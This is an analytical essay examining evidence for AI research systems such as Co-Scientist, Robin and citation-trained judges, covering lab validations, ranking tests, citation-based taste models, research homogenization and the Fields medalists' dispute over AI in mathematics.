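Binimetinib had the most striking effect. A concentration as low as 2 nanomolar halved cell viability in three of the four leukemia lines, while a much higher concentration was needed to do the same in TK6, a non-leukemia line. But in the earlier phase II trial, binimetinib alone did little for leukemia patients who had already received many treatments and whose cancer had RAS mutations.

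The trial does not rule out Co-Scientist's first proposal, which was for untreated patients. But Co-Scientist's later recommendation was for frail, heavily treated patients, who are much like those in the trial.

In the later round, which was limited to untried drugs, one of the three candidates, KIRA6, inhibited leukemia cells. The concentration that halved the cells' viability varied greatly between cell lines:

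- KG-1a (leukemia): 10 nanomolar
- NOMO-1 (leukemia): 144 nanomolar
- TK6 (not leukemia): 180 nanomolar
- HL-60 (leukemia): 870 nanomolar
- MOLM-13 (leukemia): 1,750 nanomolar

Gottweis and colleagues emphasize the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and TK6 because it might allow a dose that kills leukemia cells and spares healthy ones. However, halving the leukemia cells in HL-60 and MOLM-13 took about five and ten times as much KIRA6, respectively, as halving TK6. A patient whose leukemia resembled those lines could not expect the drug to spare healthy cells.

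The choice of cell line also affects which drugs count as failures. The other two candidates, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had a limited effect on MOLM-13, the line in which KIRA6 was weakest. If KIRA6 had been tested only on MOLM-13, it might have looked like a third failure.

Co-Scientist also proposed combinations of drugs, and the researchers tested seven. Drugs are synergistic if they do more together than their separate effects would predict. For pairs, the researchers measured this with the combination index:

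CI = d_A / D_A + d_B / D_B

Here d_A and d_B are the doses of drugs A and B that together produce an effect, and D_A and D_B are the doses of each drug alone that produce the same effect. An index below 1 means synergy. If 10 units of either drug alone halve the cells' growth, and 3 units of each together do the same, the index is 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.6.

Gottweis and colleagues classed five of the seven combinations as synergistic in MOLM-13 and three in KG-1a, but only two were synergistic in both cell lines. For three-drug combinations, they chart the largest positive interaction at any dose of the third drug, which makes the synergy look stronger than it would at a typical dose. They report no comparison with randomly chosen combinations of leukemia drugs, so it is unclear whether Co-Scientist's combinations were better than chance.

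### Liver fibrosis and the scientist's own choices

*AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to having a comparison group. The researchers studied fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, in organoids, which are tiny clusters of liver cells that they grew from human stem cells. The signaling protein TGFβ makes these organoids produce scar tissue. The researchers had engineered the cells to glow when they made collagen, the main material in scars. A drug counted as a success if it reduced the glow without killing the cells.

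Co-Scientist's task was to propose hypotheses about epigenomic changes, which are chemical changes to DNA and its packaging that switch genes on or off. Experts selected three hypotheses, each with a different drug target, and Gary Peltz, who led the study, added two targets of his own.

| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDACs | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Reduced fibrosis |
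| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | Three inhibitors | All three reduced fibrosis |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | One inhibitor | No reduction, and toxic to cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | One inhibitor | No reduction |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | One inhibitor | No reduction |

Two of Co-Scientist's three targets therefore worked, and neither of Peltz's two did. If two of the five targets were bound to work, both would be among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses targets better than Peltz, who is only one scientist.

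There is some reason to think Co-Scientist's hits were not just luck. Guan and colleagues tested 25 drugs and highlight five as effective against fibrosis, three of which they had already studied. Most drugs therefore do not seem to pass this test easily. But the study compares Co-Scientist with a scientist, so it doesn't show whether Co-Scientist's top three targets were better than its next three.

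Google DeepMind (2026) contrasts Peltz's picks, which were prominent in research on liver fibrosis, with vorinostat, a drug that only a handful of papers had linked to the disease. The contrast is real, but vorinostat had already reduced fibrosis in rodents, and drugs against Peltz's target EZH2 had done so in two mouse models.

The EZH2 drug may therefore have failed in the organoids because the mouse results do not apply to people, or because the organoids lack something the drug needs to work. Guan and colleagues note that their organoids have no immune cells, which play an important part in many liver diseases. If the second explanation is right, Peltz's choice may have been better than it looked.

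Google DeepMind also reports that vorinostat blocked 91% of a damage response that can lead to scarring. Guan and colleagues had counted the genes near which TGFβ changed the packaging of the DNA, and the 91% is the reduction in that number, not the reduction in fibrosis. The BRD4 inhibitor reduced the number by only 43%, yet it also reduced fibrosis. Two of the drugs they had already studied reduced it by 94% and 100%.

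### The gene transfer hypothesis

Co-Scientist's best-known success involved no new experiment. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it about cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that can spread antibiotic resistance. These travel in particles like those of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. The researchers had already found that cf-PICIs form their own heads and take tails from many different phages, which lets them enter many species.

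Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched this finding, which was then unpublished. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report that some of the other four hypotheses they assessed opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

Critics questioned how much of the answer Co-Scientist already had. It had been given the team's 2023 paper on how cf-PICIs take tails from phages. At that time, the researchers thought a cf-PICI could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up tails floating outside cells. Co-Scientist may have reached the answer partly because it did not apply the assumption that had held the researchers back.

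Penadés accepts that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and he credits the system with putting them together. Maria Liakata, a specialist in language processing at Queen Mary University of London, was not surprised that an AI system could combine existing information into new knowledge. But she urged caution and called Google's study "more of a showcase paper", according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025).

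Penadés has a good reply to the charge that Co-Scientist merely repeated a 2023 paper: his own team had the same information and still needed years to reach the answer, though much of that time went into experiments to confirm the answer. But the 2023 paper did make the problem easier than one whose main idea nobody has published.

The way the researchers posed the question may also have helped Co-Scientist. Horizons reports that the system received only the research question, an introduction and a list of references. But people who already know the answer can unintentionally give it away through the background they include and the papers they cite. Penadés explains in Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the team deliberately chose questions it had already explored. That made the answer easy to check, but it also meant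 that people who knew the answer wrote the question.

The evidence about the ranking is that Co-Scientist put the right hypothesis first. A random order would do that one time in five if there were only five hypotheses, and one time in a hundred if there were a hundred. The result would be much more impressive in the second case, but it would still come from only one question.

### Robin's two rounds of drugs

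Ghareeb and colleagues tested the top five candidates, one of which combined two drugs. The best of the five was Y-27632, which blocks Rho kinase, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Cells treated with it swallowed more of the fluorescent beads that stood in for debris.

The number of drugs tested in this round is uncertain. One hit in five would be a 20% success rate, but Rodriques and colleagues write in FutureHouse's account that the team tested ten candidates, which would make the rate 10% if only one worked. Ten may be right, because the preprint lists concentrations for 21 compounds, while the two rounds described in its text account for only 16.

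Y-27632 was also not a completely new idea, because Robin's literature search had found a paper in which the drug helped retinal cells from human donors swallow debris. Given that evidence, it is unsurprising that the drug ranked highly and worked. The high ranking was still useful, since finding the one relevant paper among hundreds takes time.

Ripasudil, which also blocks Rho kinase, had the largest effect of the ten drugs in the second round. This choice owes much to the first experiment, because a scientist who had seen Y-27632 work might also have tried a similar drug already in use for the eye. The comparison between the two drugs was also not quite fair, because the researchers used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632. They say that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

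The size of ripasudil's effect depends on who analyzed the data. In the preprint, Robin's analysis found that treated cells swallowed 7.5 times as much as untreated ones, while a human analysis of the same experiment found 1.75 times as much. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, a news article about Robin, gives 1.89 times for the system's analysis and 1.75 times for the human one, which would make the difference much smaller.

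Such differences can arise because an analyst has to decide which particles passing through the measuring instrument are single, living cells. The human scientists also subtracted the background signal, but that signal was too small to explain the gap in the preprint. Both analyses show that ripasudil helps. An error as large as the one in the preprint could still skew Robin's next proposals, which are based on its own analysis.

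Rodriques and colleagues report that the *Nature* version adds tests on stem cells from the human retinal pigment epithelium, which are closer to a patient's cells than the laboratory cell line used in the preprint. They also highlight KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cell's daily rhythm and that nobody had proposed for macular degeneration. KL001 is a more original suggestion than ripasudil but much further from being a treatment, because it has never been given to people.

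### Papers that passed review

Computer science has no wet laboratory, so developers have used peer review to check their systems' results. Yamada and colleagues had the second version of the AI Scientist write papers for a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. The team chose the three finished papers it thought best and submitted them. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper, about a training method that had failed to help, received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which were high enough for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as agreed with the organizers. The other two papers did not reach the threshold.

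Lu and colleagues described the same trial in *Nature* in 2026 and gave the workshop's acceptance rate as about 70%. At that rate, three average submissions would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and on average two would be accepted. One acceptance out of three therefore shows that the system can write a passable workshop paper, but not that its papers are better than the usual submissions. The trial is even weaker evidence about the system's own judgment, because people chose both the ideas to pursue and the papers to submit.

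Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) checked their system's findings more thoroughly in *CodeScientist*. The system designs and runs experiments on AI agents. It worked on 50 ideas that a researcher had picked from the many more it generated, and reported 19 possible discoveries. Outside reviewers then read the results, and the researchers inspected the code and tried to repeat the experiments. Six of the discoveries passed these checks as at least minimally sound and somewhat new.

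Six of the 19 results that CodeScientist flagged as discoveries, or about a third, therefore held up by a modest standard. The checks covered only flagged results, so they don't show how many good results the system missed. A reported success rate can also depend heavily on how strict the check is, since a laboratory that counted every flagged result would have reported all 19 as discoveries.

### Activity in a dish

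Gottweis and colleagues list several reasons why a drug that kills leukemia cells in a dish may never help a patient: the body may not absorb the drug or may break it down too fast, the drug may harm other tissues, and the cancer's surroundings may protect it. They describe their experiments as a first check on whether a hypothesis is viable, not as a replacement for animal studies and clinical trials.

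Even a drug that works in patients may not be worth developing. Cerivastatin, one of the three leukemia hits, is a statin that its manufacturer withdrew in 2001 after deaths from muscle damage. It might still be useful for a deadly cancer, but only if the benefit outweighed that danger and no safer treatment offered the same benefit. The cell test doesn't measure either condition, so cerivastatin counts as a hit for inhibiting leukemia cells, just as binimetinib does.

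The laboratory results mostly concern plausibility. They show that some of the hypotheses were at least partly true, but those hypotheses are important largely because of the diseases they address, and people chose the diseases.

### A blind test across the ranks

Researchers could find out whether a ranking is useful by testing hypotheses from every part of it. They would first fix the ranking, divide it into five equal bands and draw the same number of hypotheses at random from each. Someone outside the team would remove the ranks and scores and shuffle the hypotheses. The laboratory would then test them all in the same way, using a definition of success it had set beforehand, and the people analyzing the data would not know which band each hypothesis came from.

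The ranking would be informative if the success rate fell steadily from the top band to the bottom, but useless for this purpose if the rate stayed level, however many hits came from the top. If experts also picked their favorites from the shuffled hypotheses, the results would distinguish their skill from the system's.

The number of tests needed to check a ranking depends on how good the ranking is. If researchers compare only the top and bottom bands, and the true success rates are 60% and 10%, testing about 15 hypotheses from each band would give them a good chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 40% and 20%, they would need about 80 from each. None of the studies described here tested nearly that many.

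Gottweis and colleagues consider large-scale experimental validation infeasible because it takes so much time and money. That is true when each hypothesis needs months of work, but it is less convincing for drugs that only have to pass a standard cell test, since laboratories routinely screen large collections of compounds this way. Ghareeb and colleagues mention one such screen, which found that a cancer drug could help prevent hearing loss. Researchers could also compare Co-Scientist's scores with existing screens of approved drugs, provided the model had not learned the results from its training data.

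For open questions like the one about cf-PICIs, the easiest test would use findings that laboratories have made but not yet published. People who did not know the answers would write the questions, and the researchers would record where each correct hypothesis ranked. Fifty such questions would be far more informative than one. If each list had 20 hypotheses, one of them correct, a random ranking would put the correct one first only one time in 20.

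These tests all check whether hypotheses are true. To test significance as well, the researchers could ask specialists beforehand how much each hypothesis would matter if it were true, again without showing them the ranks. A system's top-ranked hypotheses could hold up very well in the laboratory but matter little, for example if they were minor variations on drugs that already work.

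## Whose standard of significance a trained judge applies

Laboratory tests can show which hypotheses are true, but not which of the true ones matter. Some researchers therefore train judges to predict citations or ratings, which record what scientists valued in the past. Such a judge learns the standard of the people who cited or rated the work, so it matters who they were and what their reasons were.

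### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. They define the impact of a paper p as all the citations it can expect to receive:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here c₁(p) is the number of new citations in the first year after publication, c₂(p) the number in the second, and so on. E is the expected value. By this definition, a paper has more impact if people will cite it more, whatever their reasons.

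Tong and colleagues used citation counts so far because nobody can observe future citations. They took 2.1 million papers from 2024 or earlier from the preprint server arXiv, and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. Without this matching, the more-cited paper would usually be the older one or the one from a subfield that cites heavily. They kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

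Their judge is a language model that reads two titles, abstracts and publication dates and decides which paper has more citations. Tong and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that earn rewards. For each pair, the model writes eight answers with its reasoning. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A program then compares each reward r with the rest of the group:

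A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If six of the eight answers are right, A is about +0.6 for each right answer and −1.7 for each wrong one. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. The reward depends only on the final choice, so the model can use any feature of an abstract that predicts citations, even if it has nothing to do with importance.

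### How well the judge predicts citations

The main test used 1,000 new pairs with wider citation gaps. The more-cited paper in each pair had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the paper shown first would score zero.

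The best version of the judge, a model with 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7%. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4, which wasn't trained on the citation pairs, scored 81.6%. The difference of 11 pairs in 1,000 could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, while the trained judge did better in physics and mathematics. Training brought a fairly small open model up to GPT-5.4's level, but not clearly beyond it.

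The table shows how the 30-billion-parameter model did on this and other tests, before and after training.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at the ICLR conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

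The result for 2025 papers is good evidence that the judge had not simply memorized which papers became famous. It scored 81.4% on the 194 pairs from September to December 2025, after the underlying model was released. But Tong and colleagues counted citations for the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the papers were about seven to nineteen months old. The test therefore shows that the judge can predict early attention, which may differ from the long-term impact in their definition.

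Some of what the judge learned also carries over between fields. When Tong and colleagues trained a version only on computer science, its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%. The gain in biology was smaller, and it judged only nine more of 160 pairs correctly. The biology result matters for systems like Co-Scientist and Robin, whose developers have tested them mainly in biomedicine.

Tong and colleagues obtained the high score on conference reviews using only papers from the top and bottom tenths of each year's ratings, and the typical pair differed by about six points on a ten-point scale. A laboratory choosing among its five best hypotheses has to distinguish much smaller differences, so the score is limited evidence of how well the judge would rank them.

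Tong and colleagues interpret the result for online attention, a measure that covers news, social media, patents and policy documents, as a sign that the judge has learned general patterns of scientific value. The result could also mean that the judge has learned what makes research popular, and the researchers point out that the attention score doesn't measure quality. They did rule out some simpler explanations, since the judge's advantage over the untrained model persisted when the two papers being compared came from the same computer science professor, and when they had very similar topics.

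### Rewarding ideas that the judge prefers

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train a model that proposes ideas. The model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes titles and abstracts for eight possible follow-ups. The judge compares all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Like an Elo rating, this reward is relative, so an idea that wins all seven gets the full reward even if all eight ideas are poor.

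Three language models evaluated the trained model by comparing its ideas with those it produced before training. Each was asked which of the two "papers" had more citations, and the majority decided. The larger version of the trained model won 81.5% of the comparisons, and 83.0% when the starting papers were newer than any it had trained on. It won 54.2% on average against three leading models, though it lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won.

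Much of this improvement did not depend on learning from citations. When Tong and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter judge that had not been trained on citations, the idea generator still won 73.0% of comparisons with its original version. The citation-trained judge added 8 to 13 percentage points. Training against almost any LLM judge may therefore teach a model to write ideas that other LLMs rate highly.

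Tong and colleagues offer the three evaluators' combined score of 84.4% on the main citation test as evidence that the evaluators' verdicts are reasonable. But that test used published papers with very different citation counts, and two ideas that follow up the same abstract are probably much closer in merit. Nobody carried out the ideas either, and Si and colleagues' experiment showed that opinions of an idea can fall a long way once somebody does. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest carrying out some of the ideas in future work.

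### Learning from scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues trained their judge, a reward model, on the ratings from their survey of scientists. The model gives each hypothesis separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability. When a scientist rated one hypothesis higher than another, the model is trained to score it higher too, and by a larger margin if the ratings were further apart.

In biology, the model agreed with scientists on 69% of new pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. In social science, the figures were 64%, 62% and 67%. All six exceed the 61% agreement between conference reviewers that Bao and colleagues treat as a minimum.

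These figures are lower than the citation judge's, but the task was harder. Bao and colleagues paired only hypotheses that a scientist had ranked next to each other in a list of five, so many of the pairs must have been close. The model also learned from scientists who were judging untested hypotheses, as anyone using Co-Scientist's list must. Tong and colleagues' judge learned from finished papers, whose abstracts usually reveal what the researchers found.

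However, Bao and colleagues' model doesn't predict scientists' willingness to adopt a hypothesis. It also doesn't predict significance, which the survey didn't measure. The model could replace part of a tournament's judgment of plausibility or novelty, but somebody would still have to decide how much each hypothesis would matter if it were true.

### MIRAI and a disagreement between judges

*MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) predicts papers' citations over the next one to five years without asking a language model to judge them. The system converts each paper's title and abstract into 4,096 numbers that represent its content, adds the publication date, and feeds the result to a small neural network. For papers from early 2021, its ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the ranking by actual five-year citations. Assuming the usual bell-curve pattern, this means it put about 72% of random pairs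 in the right order.

Li and Jacobson did not correct for differences between fields, so some of this accuracy may come from recognizing fields that cite heavily. They also predicted PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from papers that are themselves well cited, but the correlation was lower, at 0.47.

They then used MIRAI to select ideas. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, combined an influential older paper with a promising new one into 32 proposals, and MIRAI picked the best. In another version, Haiku itself chose the promising new papers and picked the best proposal. A third version had no selection at all. GPT-5.4 then compared the results over 300 trials:

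- It preferred MIRAI's picks to unselected ideas by 48% to 36%, with the rest ties.
- It preferred Haiku's picks to MIRAI's by 62% to 22%.

When MIRAI scored the same ideas, it rated its own picks above Haiku's 96% of the time because it had picked them for their high scores. GPT-5.4 may have disagreed because MIRAI is worse at choosing ideas, or because GPT-5.4 and Haiku favor similar qualities that have little to do with future citations. Li and Jacobson suggest following the ideas over time to see what people cite. Until then, a laboratory that switched from one judge to the other could get quite different recommendations without knowing which to trust.

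They also limited the number of proposals to 32 because, with too many, MIRAI might pick one that scored well only because of a quirk in its scoring. Co-Scientist runs the same risk in its tournament when it generates more hypotheses.

### The case for a community's verdict

A prompt reflects the views of whoever wrote it, and a panel of experts reflects the views of a few people at one time. Citations combine the choices of thousands of researchers, most of whom didn't know their citations would be used to train a judge. Tong and colleagues cite the philosopher David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges. In their view, good work is what later researchers reuse and extend, and citations record this.

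Kitcher's account of derived significance supports the argument more strongly than Hume does. On this account, most questions matter because answering them helps to answer others. Researchers who build on an answer normally cite it, so a paper's citation count is roughly the number of arrows that lead out of it in Kitcher's significance graph. Citation counts also provide a number for comparing one question with another, which the graph does not.

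Another, more practical argument for having a judge predict citations is that anyone can look them up and check the predictions. Nobody can find out what Kitcher's ideal deliberators would choose, and a prompt for "desirability" doesn't produce claims that people can check.

### What citations and ratings leave out

Citation counts don't measure whether the citing papers address an important question. If a hundred papers on a trivial question cite one another, each looks useful, although none helps to answer anything people care about. PageRank gives more weight to citations from well-cited papers, but a large enough group of trivial papers citing one another would benefit from that too.

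Citations also depend on how many people work on a topic. Tong and colleagues' matching controls for differences between fields such as physics and mathematics, but not between crowded and neglected topics within a subfield. Suppose two papers each solve half of the problem they address, but 2,000 researchers work on the first problem and only 50 on the second. The first paper will probably collect many more citations, even if the second problem affects more patients. A judge trained on such pairs would direct still more researchers to the crowded topic.

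Fashion has a similar effect. In one example, Tong and colleagues' judge compares a training algorithm with a method for generating training data. It correctly picks the algorithm, and its reasoning mentions the topic, its likely staying power and "citation momentum". These are sensible considerations for predicting citations, but a scientist choosing a project might draw the opposite conclusion, since a topic with momentum may already have enough people working on it.

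Some important papers also become influential only after a slow start, as Tong and colleagues concede. They trained their judge only on ideas that someone had pursued and written up, so its training data exclude good ideas that everyone passed over.

Hume's argument doesn't fully support using citations either. His qualified judges needed practice and freedom from prejudice, and he thought a work's greatness became clear over centuries. A citation count includes everyone who cites a paper, for any reason, and in Tong and colleagues' newest test the count covered less than two years.

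Ratings avoid some of these problems because each scientist considers the hypothesis itself. But the raters in Bao and colleagues' survey tended to favor hypotheses that resembled their own. Those personal preferences may partly cancel out across thousands of scientists, but a general preference for the kind of hypothesis that scientists already publish could remain, and the model would learn it along with their expertise.

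Citations and the survey both leave out most of the people whose wishes count in well-ordered science. Patients don't cite papers, and the survey's raters were all scientists. People with a rare disease might highly value research that few scientists would cite.

### Whether human panels do any better

Defenders of trained judges can reply that human panels have the same faults. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that conservative grant funding tends to reward low-risk proposals that leave the status quo alone. Li and Jacobson mention critics who accuse funding panels of relying on publication counts and journal prestige, and of unconscious bias against some applicants. Few panels include patients with rare diseases. A trained judge may be no worse than a committee that counts publications, and people can test the judge on thousands of pairs.

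This reply is fair, but it covers only the case where one judge replaces one panel. If every funder used the same model, a rejected applicant could not apply to a funder with a different judge.

The standard can change, because Tong and colleagues' method would also work with records of preference other than citations. Researchers could ask patients, doctors and taxpayers to choose between possible outcomes of research, and train a judge on their choices. This would include people whom citations leave out, though it would still fall short of Kitcher's ideal, in which people hear one another's wishes before they decide.

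Bao and colleagues see a limit that better data would not remove, because experts revise the standards they use to judge ideas, and a model trained on past ratings learns only the standards behind those ratings. They write that putting "current taste" into a model is feasible, but that capturing the practice that lets taste evolve is much harder. Retraining would help the model catch up with a change in standards, but only if scientists still made enough of their own choices for the change to appear in the data.

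### When many laboratories use similar rankers

A ranker can be useful to each laboratory and still be bad for the field. Suppose 20 laboratories work on the same disease and there are ten hypotheses, each with a 10% chance of being right. If all 20 use the same ranker and test its top choice, they test only one hypothesis, and the chance that anyone finds a right answer is 10%. If each picks at random, they test about nine of the ten, and the chance rises to about 60%. Each laboratory's own chance of success is 10% either way, so none would notice a problem.

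The available hypotheses partly determine how similar the choices become. Bao and colleagues compared the hypotheses that 26 models proposed for the same papers. The 19 models that answered without first reasoning at length produced very similar hypotheses, a pattern the researchers call a "hivemind". Reasoning models differed more from one another, from the other models and from the human scientists. Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies.

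The results for reasoning models are encouraging because newer systems usually rely on them. But Bao and colleagues could draw no firm conclusion about whether reasoning models cover a wider range than people do. Even if laboratories generate hundreds of different hypotheses, the same few kinds may still reach the top if similar judges rank them.

*Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) describes this risk as affecting researchers as a whole. Language models are trained on overlapping texts, so they share assumptions about what makes a hypothesis plausible. When these assumptions shape both the proposals and the reviews, separate reviewers develop the same blind spots.

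Direct evidence comes mostly from outside science. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarizes experiments in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but also more similar to one another. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies that found a small but statistically significant effect of this kind, which was stronger for tasks with tight constraints than for open-ended ones. A detailed research goal is a tight constraint, so hypothesis generation may be more vulnerable than the small average effect suggests.

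Co-Scientist's developers warn that systems like theirs could homogenize research directions. They recommend robust verification and rigorous peer review, which would catch wrong hypotheses but do little to keep research directions varied. As *Doom Researching* points out, peer review can't preserve diversity if the ideas that reach reviewers have already converged.

Other researchers have proposed more direct remedies. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) presents DivAlign, a system that suggests research directions to a whole community of researchers at once. It tries to match each person's interests while reducing overlap between people. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes reserving resources for ideas that go against the consensus. It also acknowledges that there is no agreement on how serious the danger is,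 and that human research communities can develop a monoculture without AI.

### Missing null hypotheses

Null hypotheses, which propose that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated, rarely appear in the pool. Bao and colleagues found that scientists seldom propose them and that all 26 models, including the two that search the web, propose them even less often.

Null hypotheses can matter a great deal. In the survey's example of group loans, a null hypothesis might be that shared responsibility makes no difference to repayment and that more reliable people choose group loans. If that were true, lenders could drop the shared-responsibility rule, which burdens poor borrowers.

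Bao and colleagues think the models learned this habit from the literature, because scientists tend not to publish failed studies. A null hypothesis is interesting only if people expected an effect, so proposing a good one also requires knowing what a field takes for granted. A tournament can't correct the shortage of null hypotheses, since it ranks only the hypotheses it receives. A judge trained on citations might make the shortage worse if null results attract fewer citations.

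Bao and colleagues analyzed 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 to see whether AI has changed what scientists publish. On average, 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science contained no null claim. The share had been falling before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but then rose in both fields. It rose more sharply in medicine, where researchers use more AI.

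They also measured the spread of ideas. A program placed each paper at a point in a space where similar papers are close together, and they calculated the papers' average distance from the center of the field. In medicine, the spread grew at first after language models arrived, then shrank.

Bao and colleagues attribute these changes to AI, and the sharper change in medicine fits that explanation. But comparing two fields before and after one date can't establish the cause. Medicine was also coming out of a pandemic that had redirected much of its research. The AI detector recognizes only papers that mention AI in the title or abstract, so it misses scientists who use a chatbot without saying so there. Chatbots may also have changed how scientists write abstracts without changing their studies, for instance by leaving out a null result that still appears in the paper. The average distance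 from the center can also shrink because one popular topic grows, even if no other topic disappears.

The corpus also contains almost no evidence about rankers. Google first described Co-Scientist in 2025, so few scientists can have chosen a project using an AI ranking and published it by the end of that year. If rankers narrow research, the effect would appear in later papers.

### The mathematicians' dispute

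On September 11, 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many areas of mathematics, but object that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark when solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

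Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the statement came at the end of a week in which OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) points out in *The Mathematicians are struggling* that mathematicians had decided these problems deserved more attention. The companies were following a ranking that the mathematical community had published.

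According to the medalists, the ranking worked because of how people solved problems. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. A machine can provide the solution without that process. Similarly, citations may be a fair sign of value while scientists choose their projects for other reasons, but a poor one once an idea generator is rewarded for predicting them.

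In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) disputes the claim that understanding is the primary goal of mathematics. He describes a spectrum between mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means, and those who mainly want understanding and value problems as a means. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he doesn't want to tell a large share of mathematicians that their temperament is wrong. If he is right, a judge trained on the whole community's choices would average the preferences of people who rank these two aims differently.

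Gowers agrees that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the differences between successive cubes. He got nowhere with the theorem, but understood difference sequences much better when he met them later. A ranking based on what a project is likely to produce would leave out the main benefit here, which went to the person doing the work.

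In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but blames the profession's own institutions. He writes that departments count papers and citations, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing what those institutions reward.

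Doğan's criticism applies directly to judges that learn from citations. Tong and colleagues' judge was most accurate in mathematics, at 89.7%, but the medalists and their critics disagree about whether the profession has been rewarding the right things, not about which papers will be cited. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, suggests in *If math is more than proof* (2026) giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. If mathematicians adopted his proposal, a judge trained on today's citations would keep applying the old standard until enough new papers and citations had accumulated to retrain it.
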